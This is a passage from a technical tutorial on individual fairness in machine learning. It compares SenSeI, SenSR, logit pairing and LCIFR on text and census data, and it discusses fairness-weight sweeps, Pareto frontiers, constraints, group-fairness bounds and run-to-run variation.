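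SenSR also has no fairness weight. Yurochkin and Sun compared the two methods on artificial data whose labels were biased along a direction that the metric ignores. SenSR ignored that direction completely even at ε = 0, while SenSeI moved gradually from following the biased labels to ignoring the direction as ρ increased.

Counterfactual logit pairing needs no metric. Garg, Perot and colleagues designed it for toxicity classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), after a baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. For each training comment that contains an identity word, the method swaps in another identity word at random and penalises the difference between the logits of the two versions. Garg and colleagues used the absolute difference, which Yurochkin and Sun replaced with the squared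 difference to match SenSeI.

The random swap takes little compute but can miss rare problems. Suppose a comment has 24 possible swaps, one of which changes the logit by 10 while the others change nothing. The average penalty is 100/24, or about 4.2, while the worst case is 100. Random swaps also cover only comments that contain a listed word, while SenSeI can search for a counterpart to any comment.

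Both methods assume that swapped comments deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample, since people often use the first as an insult but not the second. Requiring equal scores there could harm the group that the method should protect, so they also tried a version that penalises differences only for comments labelled non-toxic. Yurochkin and Sun built their metric from swaps without this exception. Their consistency measure covers every test comment that contains an identity word, so some predictions it counts as inconsistent may be correct.

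### Comments and biographies

In both text experiments, Yurochkin and Sun encoded each item with a version of BERT already trained on related text, then used each method to train a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on the resulting vectors. Every batch contained equal numbers of items from each class, which improves balanced accuracy. They set ρ to 5 and averaged results over ten random splits into 70% training and 30% test data.

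The Toxic Comments experiments used a random 25 of the 50 identity words in training and all 50 in testing, so the test included words the methods had not seen. A comment counts as consistent only if the decision stays the same under all 50 words. For Bias in Bios, the model chose among 28 occupations, and each test biography had one altered version, with the pronouns swapped and the name replaced by one from the other gender. In the table, the group spread is the standard deviation of balanced accuracy across nine identity groups. The gender gap is the typical (root-mean-square) difference, across occupations, between the shares of men and women whom the model classifies correctly.

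| Method | Toxic Comments: balanced accuracy | Consistency | Group spread | Bias in Bios: balanced accuracy | Consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% | 4.4 points | 84.2% | 94.2% | 12.0 points |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 3.5 points | 84.3% | 97.7% | 8.6 points |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 3.6 points | 84.2% | 97.6% | 8.7 points |
| Logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 3.8 points | 84.1% | 97.4% | 8.7 points |

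On Toxic Comments, SenSeI raised consistency by 15.2 points and lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6 points. The decision on more than a fifth of the comments still depended on which identity word they contained. Logit pairing came within a point of SenSeI's consistency and was slightly more accurate, so SenSeI's compute-intensive search added little on average in this experiment. Differences this small may be within the noise, as discussed in the section on run-to-run variation.

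On Bias in Bios, all three fair methods reached nearly the same consistency, and none lost noticeable accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender helps the model avoid accidental links between gender and occupation in the training data. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical reason in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*. They prove that a fairness penalty can help a model stay accurate on a population with a different make-up, provided that the true relationship between inputs and labels respects the fair metric, and so does not depend on what the metric ignores. For example, a model that sees few female attorneys in training may do badly on a population with more of them, and ignoring gender helps to correct this.

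### Income on Adult

On Adult, the same kind of penalty lowered accuracy considerably. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose decision stays the same when the record changes between "husband" and "wife". Gender and race consistency is the share whose decision is the same for all four combinations of gender and race. Yurochkin and Sun set ρ to 40, left out logit pairing because it is unclear how to define a counterfactual for a census record, and copied the results of the older methods from Yurochkin and colleagues. One of these methods, adversarial debiasing, trains a classifier against a network that tries to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output. The table also includes BuDRO, a method for ensembles of decision trees. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) introduced BuDRO and uses the same measures on Adult.

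| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 points |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 points |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 points |
| SenSeI, ρ = 40 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 4.3 points |
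| BuDRO | 81.5% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 11.4 points |

On Adult, SenSeI raised spouse consistency from 84.8% to 94.5% and had the smallest gender gap, but balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 76.8%. Compared with SenSR, its spouse consistency was 1.1 points higher, while its balanced accuracy, gender consistency and race consistency were each 2.1 points lower. SenSeI's main advantage over SenSR on this dataset is therefore its smaller gender gap.

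Ignoring the sensitive directions can't explain most of the lost accuracy, since they contain little information that the classifier needs. The flattening shown in the worked example is a likelier cause. At ρ = 40, training heavily penalizes the model for responding to any feature, including education and working hours. BuDRO almost matched SenSeI on both consistency measures and had 4.7 points higher balanced accuracy, so individual fairness on Adult doesn't require such a large loss. However, BuDRO's gender gap was much larger.

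In a 2026 rerun by Zhao and Ng, balanced accuracy on Adult was 71.0% for SenSeI and 76.7% for SenSR, and SenSeI again had fewer violations. When they tuned their own method, and a related one that penalises differences between neighbours in a graph, to match SenSeI's violation rate, both were about 2.5 points more accurate than SenSeI. This comparison favours the tuned methods, because Zhao and Ng ran SenSeI with its default settings and measured violations with the score that their own method trains on.

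### Moving the penalty to an encoder

SenSeI limits how much a classifier's outputs can change but doesn't directly limit the representations inside it. In the text experiments, the BERT vectors were fixed before SenSeI's training began, so another team that received those vectors would get no protection from SenSeI's penalty.

The classifier's hidden layer isn't safe to share either. Suppose the hidden layer in the worked example stores $s$ and $u$ separately, and the final layer gives $s$ a weight of zero. The penalty is then 0.01, the lowest possible for that response to $u$. Anyone who trains a new final layer on the same two numbers can restore the weight of 0.5 on $s$, which raises the penalty back to 1.21.

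A producer could apply the penalty to an encoder $f$ instead. The version here is a construction, which neither *SenSeI* nor the SenSR paper tested. It trains the encoder together with a helper classifier $q$, as LCIFR does:

$$\min_{f,q}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y,q(f(X)))\right]+\rho\,R(f),\qquad R(f)=\sup_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\Pi\left[\|f(X)-f(X')\|_2^2\right]$$

with the same budget ε on the average distance between people. The distance between representations replaces the distance between outputs. The dual and the training loop carry over as long as the encoder is continuous. If the later tasks are unknown, the producer would add a decoder.

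The scale of the representation now has to be fixed. As with LCIFR's target, an encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking all its numbers without raising the task loss, because the helper can scale them back up. One remedy is to rescale every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before computing the penalty. The producer would also have to choose ρ again, since a value of 5 chosen for logits is no guide to the right value for 20 unfamiliar coordinates.

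With SenSeI's metric, a simple baseline is for the producer to delete the sensitive directions from each record and release what remains. The squared distance between two such representations equals the fair distance between the two people, so the penalty is at most ε without any training. A trained encoder is worthwhile only if it is more useful to consumers or suppresses more proxies, such as the husband and wife categories, which deletion barely affected.

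The closest published methods are LCIFR and LASSI, a method for images by Peychev and colleagues. Both limit how far each person may move, whereas SenSeI limits the average movement. Mukherjee and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, aligning the distributions of representations from two populations can also improve individual fairness. They note that such alignment is uncommon in individual fairness research.

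A consumer who later trains a classifier on the representations could undo part of the protection by putting a large weight on a small difference, as with LCIFR's δ. If the encoder stores $0.05s$ in one coordinate, a weight of 10 recovers the full $0.5s$ of the original model. More generally, if the classifier's output changes by at most $B$ for each unit of distance between representations, its own SenSeI penalty, with squared differences, is at most $B^2R(f)$. When $R(f)$ is 0.01, this bound is 0.01 for $B=1$ but 1 for $B=10$. To prevent this, the producer would have to persuade consumers to keep their weights small.

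Decisions with a cutoff have no finite $B$, so the consumer would need LCIFR's robust training against shifts of up to a radius $r$. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $R(f)/r^2$ of people have a counterpart within ε whose representation lies at distance $r$ or more from their own. With $R(f)=0.0004$ and $r=0.1$, that is at most 4%. Everyone else gets the same decision as their counterparts if the classifier's decision about them does not change within the radius.

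The consumer can't tell from the average who is in the 4%. To find out, the producer would need a separate bound for each person, as in LCIFR. LCIFR's exact solver can't express a squared distance, but it can express movement along the sensitive directions, which is linear. A producer who set ε to 0 could therefore combine SenSeI's metric with LCIFR's certificates, at least for encoders small enough for the solver.

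## Sweeping the fairness weight to draw a frontier

LCIFR and SenSeI both leave the fairness weight to the user, and a result at one weight reveals little about how the method would perform at another. A sweep involves training the same model at many weights and recording the fairness and utility of each version. The best of these models trace an estimate of the fairness–utility frontier, where improving either fairness or utility means losing some of the other.

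### Ten weights on one dataset

1. Fix everything except the weight: the data split, the similarity rule, the network, and the measures of fairness and usefulness.
2. Train once without the fairness loss, then at weights that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, until the model collapses.
3. Measure every model on validation data.
4. Discard each model that another one dominates. A model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.
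5. Add more weights wherever two neighbouring models are far apart.
6. Plot the surviving models, using test data.

The sweep multiplies the fairness weight by a factor at each step because the effect of the fairness loss depends on its size relative to the task loss. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the fairness term's relative weight, while raising it from 10 to 10.1 increases it by only 1%.

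Ruoss and colleagues ran such a sweep for LCIFR on Communities and Crime, with the rule that combines numerical noise with changes of state.

| γ | Accuracy | Certified rate | Model that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.36% | 6.15% | γ = 5 |
| 0.1 | 84.62% | 9.23% | γ = 2 |
| 0.2 | 84.87% | 12.05% | none |
| 0.5 | 84.36% | 18.46% | γ = 5 |
| 1 | 84.10% | 33.08% | γ = 5 |
| 2 | 84.62% | 52.31% | none |
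| 5 | 84.36% | 61.28% | none |
| 10 | 81.79% | 62.82% | none |
| 20 | 50.77% | 100% | none |
| 50 | 50.77% | 100% | none |

Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of communities out of 390, although the paper lists 399 test communities. Up to γ = 5, the models classify between 328 and 331 communities correctly, while the number of certified communities rises from 24 to 239. Raising γ to 5 therefore improved certified fairness with almost no loss of accuracy, and the baseline without a fairness loss isn't on the frontier.

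Even a tiny difference in accuracy can keep a model from being dominated. The model at γ = 0.2 stays on the frontier because it classifies one more community correctly than the model at γ = 2, even though the latter certifies 157 more. With 390 test cases, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a producer could reasonably treat accuracies within a point of each other as equal. The model at γ = 5 would then dominate all those at smaller weights. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the small gains in accuracy to randomness in training and to a network large enough to be both accurate and fair.

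Going from γ = 5 to γ = 10 adds six certified communities and loses ten correct predictions. The paper's main results for this dataset use γ = 10 because the search tried 1 and 10 but nothing in between. Step 5 of the procedure guards against such gaps. Each new encoder needs its own certificates, which take about eight minutes per weight at 1.23 seconds per community.

Ruoss and colleagues recommend raising γ until validation accuracy falls below what the producer requires. If the producer requires 84%, this rule would give γ = 5 from the table, and if the producer requires 80%, it would give γ = 10. No model reaches 85%.

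Another way to choose a model is to combine the two measures into one score. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, trained encoders to preserve the distances between people on their non-protected attributes. They tried weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on each of two loss terms, kept the undominated models, and reported the best one for utility, for individual fairness, and for the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean can mislead. On the Crime sweep it gives sensible scores of 71.0 at γ = 5 and 71.1 at γ = 10, but it gives the model at γ = 20, which is no better than guessing, a higher score (67.3) than the model at γ = 2 (64.7). Subtracting the accuracy of guessing before taking the mean would fix this, since a model no better than guessing would then score zero.

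### Collapse

At γ = 20 and above, the model gives every community the same answer, so the certified rate is 100%. Its accuracy is 198 out of 390, about the same as guessing.

The total loss explains why this happens so abruptly. Suppose a useful model has a task loss of 0.37 and a fairness loss of 0.02 that training can't remove. A collapsed model that gives every community a probability of 50% has a task loss of 0.69 and no fairness loss. At γ = 10 the totals are 0.57 and 0.69, so the useful model has the lower loss. At γ = 20 they are 0.77 and 0.69, so the collapsed model does. The switch comes at γ = 16, with no gradual decline before it.

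Collapse happens at a lower fairness weight when one label is much more common, because guessing then gives a lower task loss. In the German Credit training data, 70.5% of people have the more common label, and a model that predicts that probability for everyone has a task loss of 0.61. If a useful model's task loss is 0.50 and its fairness loss is again 0.02, the collapsed model has the lower total loss at any weight above 5.5. Ruoss and colleagues used γ = 10 on this dataset.

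This helps to explain LCIFR's collapse on German Credit under the combined rule. In the test set, 142 people have the more common label and 58 have the other. An accuracy of 70.0% and a balanced accuracy of 49.8% are possible only if the model classified 139 of the 142 and 1 of the 58 correctly. It therefore gave 196 of the 200 people the same label.

Compared with the baseline, this model loses 19.4 points of balanced accuracy but only 6 points of ordinary accuracy. Because it also certifies 27.5 percentage points more people, it would look like a good trade-off on a plot of ordinary accuracy. A sweep should therefore use balanced accuracy, and the plot should include the constant model, which any method can produce without training.

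### SenSeI's curves

In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun plotted balanced accuracy against prediction consistency as they increased the fairness weight ρ. On Toxic Comments, accuracy fell as consistency rose, and SenSeI was more consistent but less accurate than counterfactual logit pairing. On Bias in Bios, consistency rose without a drop in accuracy.

One reason is that the biographies are easier to treat consistently, since each has one altered version and a comment has 49. If each of the 49 replacements changed the decision in 0.5% of comments, independently of the others, about 78% of comments would count as consistent, compared with 99.5% if there were only one replacement. The consistency axes of the two plots therefore can't be compared directly.

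Consistency also doesn't capture changes in predicted probability that don't cross the decision threshold. For the comments, Yurochkin and Sun therefore measured the standard deviation of the predicted probability of toxicity across the 50 versions of each comment, averaged over comments. At ρ = 5 this was 0.029 for SenSeI, 0.032 for logit pairing and 0.072 for ordinary training. SenSeI did better than logit pairing on this measure, and on a similar one for the biographies, at every weight they tried.

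SenSR can't produce a curve like this because it has no fairness weight. Varying ε doesn't help, since SenSR can move people freely along the sensitive directions even at ε = 0. In Yurochkin and Sun's artificial example, if the decision boundary depended on the biased direction, SenSR could move a person across it and produce a high loss, so the trained classifier ignored that direction at every ε.

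Yurochkin and Sun plotted no such curve for Adult and reported only one weight, ρ = 40. SenSeI lost 6.1 points of balanced accuracy at that weight, and without the curve it is unclear whether a smaller weight would have kept most of the consistency with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The choice of axes also determines which models are on the frontier. On Adult, if the fairness axis is consistency across gender and race, an ordinary classifier trained without the sensitive directions dominates SenSeI. If the axis is spouse consistency, SenSeI is undominated, but only because it is a tenth of a point ahead of BuDRO. On artificial data, Lahoti and colleagues found the same dependence on the choice of axes. Their encoder beat Zemel and colleagues' prototypes on accuracy, consistency and equal true positive rates, but did worse on demographic parity.

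### Equal weights with different meanings

A weight of 5 in LCIFR is not comparable to a weight of 5 in SenSeI, because the two fairness losses respond differently to scale. Doubling every output quadruples SenSeI's penalty. Doubling every coordinate of an LCIFR encoder's output raises a distance from 0.35 to 0.70 and, at δ = 0.1, the loss from 0.25 to 0.60.

Even within SenSeI, the same ρ can penalize the same change in logits by different amounts, because the penalty averages the squared differences over the classes. Yurochkin and Sun used ρ = 5 for both text datasets. Suppose one logit changes by 2 and the others stay the same, giving a squared difference of 4. With the two classes of Toxic Comments, the average is 2 and the penalty adds 10 to the loss. With the 28 occupations of Bias in Bios, the average is 0.14 and the penalty adds 0.7.

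Comparisons between methods often overlook the effect of the fairness weight γ. *FETA* (2022), which introduces a method for training and verifying individually fair networks, compares it with LCIFR at γ = 1.0 "for the sake of fair comparison". Ruoss and colleagues had chosen γ = 10 for German Credit and γ = 0.1 for Law School, two of the datasets in that comparison. In the Crime sweep, 33% of communities are certified at γ = 1 and 61% at γ = 5, with nearly the same accuracy. Comparing whole frontiers avoids the need to match weights.

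### What a weighted sum can miss

If a model exactly minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and both weights are positive, no other model dominates it on those losses. But some undominated models may not minimise any weighted sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design, gives both results and a condition that rules out such gaps. The condition is that the set of all loss pairs that some model achieves, together with all worse pairs, is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Varying the weights can then reach the whole frontier.

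Three models are enough to show the gap:

| Model | Task loss | Fairness loss | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.550 |
| Middle | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.508 | 0.524 | 0.540 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.525 |

No weight selects the middle model, even though neither of the other models dominates it. The accurate model has the lowest total at weights below 0.4, and the fair model does at weights above 0.4. If a regulator allowed a fairness loss of at most 0.20, the middle model would be the best choice, but the sweep would return the fair one.

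*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example of this kind in which weighted sums find only two of three undominated decision policies and miss the one with the highest value to the people affected. A weighted Tchebycheff rule finds all three. It measures how far each loss is above its best achievable value, multiplies that gap by a weight, and minimises the larger product instead of the sum. In the table, the best achievable values are 0.40 and 0.05. With a weight of 2 on the task loss and 1 on the fairness loss, the accurate model scores 0.25, the fair model 0.20 and the middle model 0.12, so the rule selects the middle model.

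How much this matters depends on the model. According to *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), weighted sums of the groups' losses cover the whole frontier when each loss is strongly convex, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. However, training a network usually finds a local minimum, and *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) notes that local minima can include models that exactly minimizing the weighted sum would skip. The gaps that theory predicts in the frontier may therefore not appear in practice.

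*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes a network that edits other networks so that they comply with requirements. Reassuringly, on Adult, training it with weighted sums gave a frontier similar to that of a search method that does not assume convexity, although the weighted sums required trying many more weights. The search method guarantees undominated models only on the training data.

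Weights need careful choosing even when the frontier is convex, because equal steps in the weight don't give equal steps along the curve. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found this on a convex test problem and, on a concave one, found jumps from one end of the frontier to the other. In the Crime sweep, doubling γ from 1 to 2 adds 19 points to the certified rate, from 5 to 10 adds 1.5, and from 10 to 20 adds 37. No model has a certified rate between 63% and 100%. Trying weights such as 12, 14 and 16 would show whether useful models exist in that gap or training jumps straight to collapse.

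### A constraint or a weight

Instead of choosing a weight, a producer can fix the permitted fairness loss κ and let training find the weight. For LCIFR, this would mean minimising the task loss subject to an average fairness loss of at most κ, with γ changing after each batch:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \gamma+\eta\,(\bar L_F-\kappa)\}$$

where $\bar L_F$ is the average fairness loss in the batch and η a step size. The weight rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. SenSeI already sets its price on distance in this way. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test the idea for γ.

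Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that non-negotiable requirements should be imposed as constraints. Their simplest example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2, subject to $\sin x \le 0.6$. The minimum is 0.8, but minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$ does not give this solution for any $c$. For $c$ below 1 the answer is $x=\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and for $c$ above 1 it is $x=0$, where $\cos x$ is 1. The solution switches suddenly at $c=1$, as in the example of collapse.

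Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The adjustable weight reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer grid might contain a suitable weight. However, finding it takes many training runs, while the adjustable weight increased the time for a single run by about 5%.

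They also argue that an explicit limit on the parity gap improves accountability. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a limit of 0.05, and they can see when the limit is raised to 0.08. Lowering a fairness weight from 10 to 5 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

Constraints have drawbacks too. The adjustable weight can oscillate, and in the cosine example it needs extra damping to converge. A model that meets the limit on the training data may not meet it on new people. If no useful model can meet the limit, the constraint causes the same collapse as a large weight.

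Limiting LCIFR's fairness loss also doesn't determine the share of people certified, which is probably what a regulator would care about. An average loss of 0.02 could mean that everyone's worst counterpart is 0.02 beyond δ, or that 2% of people have one that is 1.0 beyond it, and the certified rates in the two cases could differ greatly. A producer who wanted to certify, say, 95% of people would have to run another sweep, trying several values of κ and checking each on validation data.

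Constraints therefore suit cases where a law or contract sets a limit on something that training can measure directly, such as the parity gap. A weight is better when fairness is one of several aims, when nobody has agreed on a threshold, or when the goal is to show decision-makers their options.

### A limit on the frontier for group fairness

Better training can't remove every loss of accuracy caused by fairness constraints. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when two groups have different true shares of positive outcomes (base rates), their error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity gap.

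Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women would repay a loan. Call these base rates $b_0$ and $b_1$, the lender's approval rates $r_0$ and $r_1$, and its error rates in the two groups $e_0$ and $e_1$. If the lender approves only 20% of men, at least 10% of men would have repaid but get rejected. In general, the difference between the base rate and the approval rate in group $a$ is an average of individual differences between outcome and decision, so it can't exceed the share of people for whom the two disagree:

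$$|b_a-r_a| = \left|\mathbb{E}[Y-\hat Y\mid S=a]\right| \le \mathbb{E}\left[|Y-\hat Y|\mid S=a\right] = e_a$$

Now split the difference in base rates into three parts:

$$b_0-b_1=(b_0-r_0)+(r_0-r_1)+(r_1-b_1)\le e_0+|r_0-r_1|+e_1$$

Moving the parity gap to the other side gives

$$e_0+e_1\ge (b_0-b_1)-|r_0-r_1|$$

If two groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, a lender that approves both at the same rate has error rates on the two groups that add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Allowing a parity gap of 5 points lowers the minimum sum to 15 points.

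The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split between the groups. A lender with perfect foresight could approve 20% of each group and be wrong about 10% of each, or approve 30% of each group and be wrong about none of the men and 20% of the women. If two thirds of applicants are men, the overall error is 10% in the first case and 6.7% in the second. Minimising overall error therefore concentrates the errors in the smaller group.

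The same bound applies to every classifier that uses a representation if the best adversary's score replaces the parity gap. If the best possible adversary has a balanced accuracy of 52%, its score is 0.04, and at these base rates any such classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 16 points.

Zhao and Gordon varied an adversary's weight on the Adult dataset, where the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women.

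| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

The errors are always well above the bound, because income is hard to predict from these records even without a fairness term. This is why raising the weight to 5 cut the parity gap by 15.7 points while adding only 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 cut the gap by only another 0.4 points and added 3.5 points of error. As on Crime, the useful part of the sweep ends well before the largest weight.

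### Why individual fairness has a different limit

The proof depends on approval rates, which individual fairness does not constrain. Suppose the 30% of men and 10% of women who would repay are exactly those with an income above some cutoff, and the similarity rule counts two people as similar when they differ only in gender. A lender who approves everyone above the cutoff makes no mistakes and gives the same decision to each person and their counterpart of the other gender. The difference in base rates does not reduce accuracy, even though the parity gap is 20 points.

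On the Adult census data, LCIFR certified everyone under the gender-only rule and lost almost no accuracy, although the base rates for men and women differ by almost 20 points. Zhang and Sun reran LCIFR in 2025 on three datasets, including the census data, and changing the protected attribute altered no decisions in their tests.

Individual fairness lowers accuracy when similar people have different true outcomes, since a single decision can't be right for both. If 1,000 people include 60 separate pairs of this kind, any model that gives both people in each pair the same decision makes at least 60 mistakes, so its accuracy is at most 94%. Broader similarity rules create more such pairs, which is one reason LCIFR lost more accuracy on Adult under the combined rule than under the gender-only rule. If the recorded outcomes are biased, some of the decisions counted as mistakes may correct that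 bias.

The group bound applies to individual fairness when the groups are close under the chosen distance. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then limits the parity gap to the earthmover distance between the groups. With base rates of 30% and 10% and an earthmover distance of 0.05, a model that satisfied their inequality for every pair at $L=1$ would have group error rates that sum to at least 15 percentage points. LCIFR and SenSeI don't enforce that inequality for every pair, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to either.

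### The shape of the frontier under equalized odds

Equalized odds allows perfect prediction even when base rates differ, so its frontier has a different shape again. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies a general version called separation, which requires the decision to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. Xu measures utility by $I(\hat Y;Y)$, the information the decision gives about the outcome, and violation of separation by $I(\hat Y;S\mid Y)$, the additional information it gives about the group once the outcome is known. The two add up to the total information the decision gives about outcome and group together.

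Fairness and utility need not trade off in general, but Xu identifies a setting in which they must. Suppose the record $X$ contains nothing about the group beyond what the outcome explains, and every outcome occurs in every group. A predictor that meets separation exactly can then be no more useful than the best predictor that uses only $X$. Any further gain has to come from using the group, which violates separation. In Xu's experiments on Adult, models exceeded the utility achievable from $X$ alone only when they violated separation.

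Xu also proves that a frontier becomes concave if the predictor may make a random draw and publish it with the decision. Each further reduction of the same size in the violation then lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Choosing at random between two fixed predictors is enough to get as close as desired to any point on this frontier.

The Crime sweep's measures differ from Xu's, but their averages mix in the same way when a producer chooses between models at random. Using the γ = 5 model with a probability of 92% and the constant model otherwise would give an expected accuracy of 81.8%, the same as at γ = 10, and an expected certified rate of 64.2% instead of 62.8%. But the producer would have to make one draw for everybody, because with separate draws, two similar communities could face different models and get different decisions. A single draw would still have an 8% chance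 of giving every community the same useless answer.

### Frontiers from limited data

Theorems about frontiers usually assume that the population is fully known, but a sweep uses only a sample. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) measure the effect of this limitation when one model must be used for two groups, as American lending law is commonly understood to require. A model is on their frontier if no other model lowers one group's error, or the difference between the groups' errors, without making another of these three quantities worse. They use linear regression and trace the frontier by varying a weight λ on one group's error.

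For any λ, a model fitted to a sample has a weighted population error at least as high as the ideal model's. Estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so a planner who chose λ to protect a small group may end up with a model that suits a different λ. Fallah and colleagues show the same pattern in logistic regression.

The advice on collecting data depends on what the planner already knows. If a lender knows the characteristics of all its applicants but has repayment records for only some of them, it should collect more records from the group with the larger weight, the noisier outcomes or the more relevant variation in characteristics. If it doesn't know those characteristics, and they predict repayment very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar amounts of data from each.

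They also bound the error along the whole frontier at once. A sweep needs this because the same data produce every point, so the errors are correlated. Each group's contribution to the bound shrinks with the square root of its sample size, so halving that contribution takes four times as many people from the group. With 10,000 men and 100 women, the women's contribution is about ten times the men's if the groups are otherwise alike, and recruiting more men would barely tighten the bound.

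Fallah and colleagues don't cover neural encoders or certified rates, but anyone who sweeps LCIFR's γ can check for uneven effects by plotting each group's accuracy and certified rate separately. In the Crime sweep, the certified rate rises from 6% to 61% for the 390 communities as a whole, but a small subset of them could have gained almost nothing.

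## Measuring variation across seeds, splits and tuning

A sweep produces one point on the frontier for each fairness weight, but training the model again would move that point. Run-to-run variation is the spread of results from repeating the same method with a different random seed, data split or tuning choice. It can be larger than the difference between two methods.

### Where the variation comes from

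| Source | What differs between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | the random numbers a network starts from | change only the starting weights |
| Batch order | the sequence in which training visits people | change only the shuffling |
| Data split | who is in the training set and who is in the test set | change only the split |
| Sampled counterfactuals | which swapped words or altered records training uses | change only the sample |
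| Tuning choice | fairness weight, learning rate, decision threshold, stopping point | repeat the whole search |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and one seed often controls several sources of variation. In an experiment by Zhao and Ng, for example, the seed sets both the initial weights and the data split, so we can't tell from the spread over their five seeds which of the two matters more.

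Software can also add a source of variation that its user doesn't know about. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that corrected decisions differed between identical runs, even though the seeds of its three classifiers were fixed. The cause was a function in the Fairlearn library that draws some decisions at random and has its own seed, which had not been set.

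Many papers train one model and report a bootstrap interval. The bootstrap draws people from the test set with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. It captures variation from the choice of test set, but it keeps the trained model fixed, so it misses variation from anything that changes the model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares the bootstrap interval with the variation between training runs for a speech model, using six runs that differ only in their seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from one run.

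### Weights or batch order

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the first two sources in the table. They trained a small network to predict income from US census records, with gender as the protected attribute, and kept the data split fixed. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. They trained 50 models with the same batch order and different initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights and different batch orders.

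They recorded the fairness measure after each epoch, or pass through the data, from the 100th to the 300th. The average correlation in fairness between runs was 0.94 when they shared a batch order and 0.04 when they shared initial weights. Results were similar on two other datasets and with two other group measures. Batch order therefore caused nearly all the variation.

The most recent training batches have the most influence on a model's fairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and continued training them all on the same sequence of batches. Regardless of earlier training, the models' fairness scores converged within about an epoch. A model recently trained on many examples of high-earning women is slightly more likely to predict a high income for women, and reshuffling the data for the next epoch changes this again.

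This suggests a way to estimate the variation with little compute, by measuring fairness at many epochs of one run. The scores from 200 separate runs and from the last 200 epochs of a single run had nearly the same distribution, with a maximum gap of 0.07 between the two cumulative curves. This estimate captures the effect of batch order but not of the data split, the sampled counterfactuals or the tuning. The tests used networks that had already reached a stable accuracy, so the estimate may fail for a method that is still oscillating.

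A developer can use the same finding to make a model look fairer than its training method would normally make it. One extra epoch that ended with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women made an ordinary model about as fair as models trained with dedicated fairness methods. An epoch that ended with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made it much less fair, with little change in overall performance.

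### Why fairness moves more than accuracy

Accuracy averages over the whole test set, while a group measure may depend on a few hundred people. Adult's test set includes about 5,000 women, of whom about 565 earn more than $50,000. If a new seed changes the decisions for 28 of those 565 from "yes" to "no", the share of high-earning women classified correctly falls by 5 percentage points, while overall accuracy falls by less than 0.2 points.

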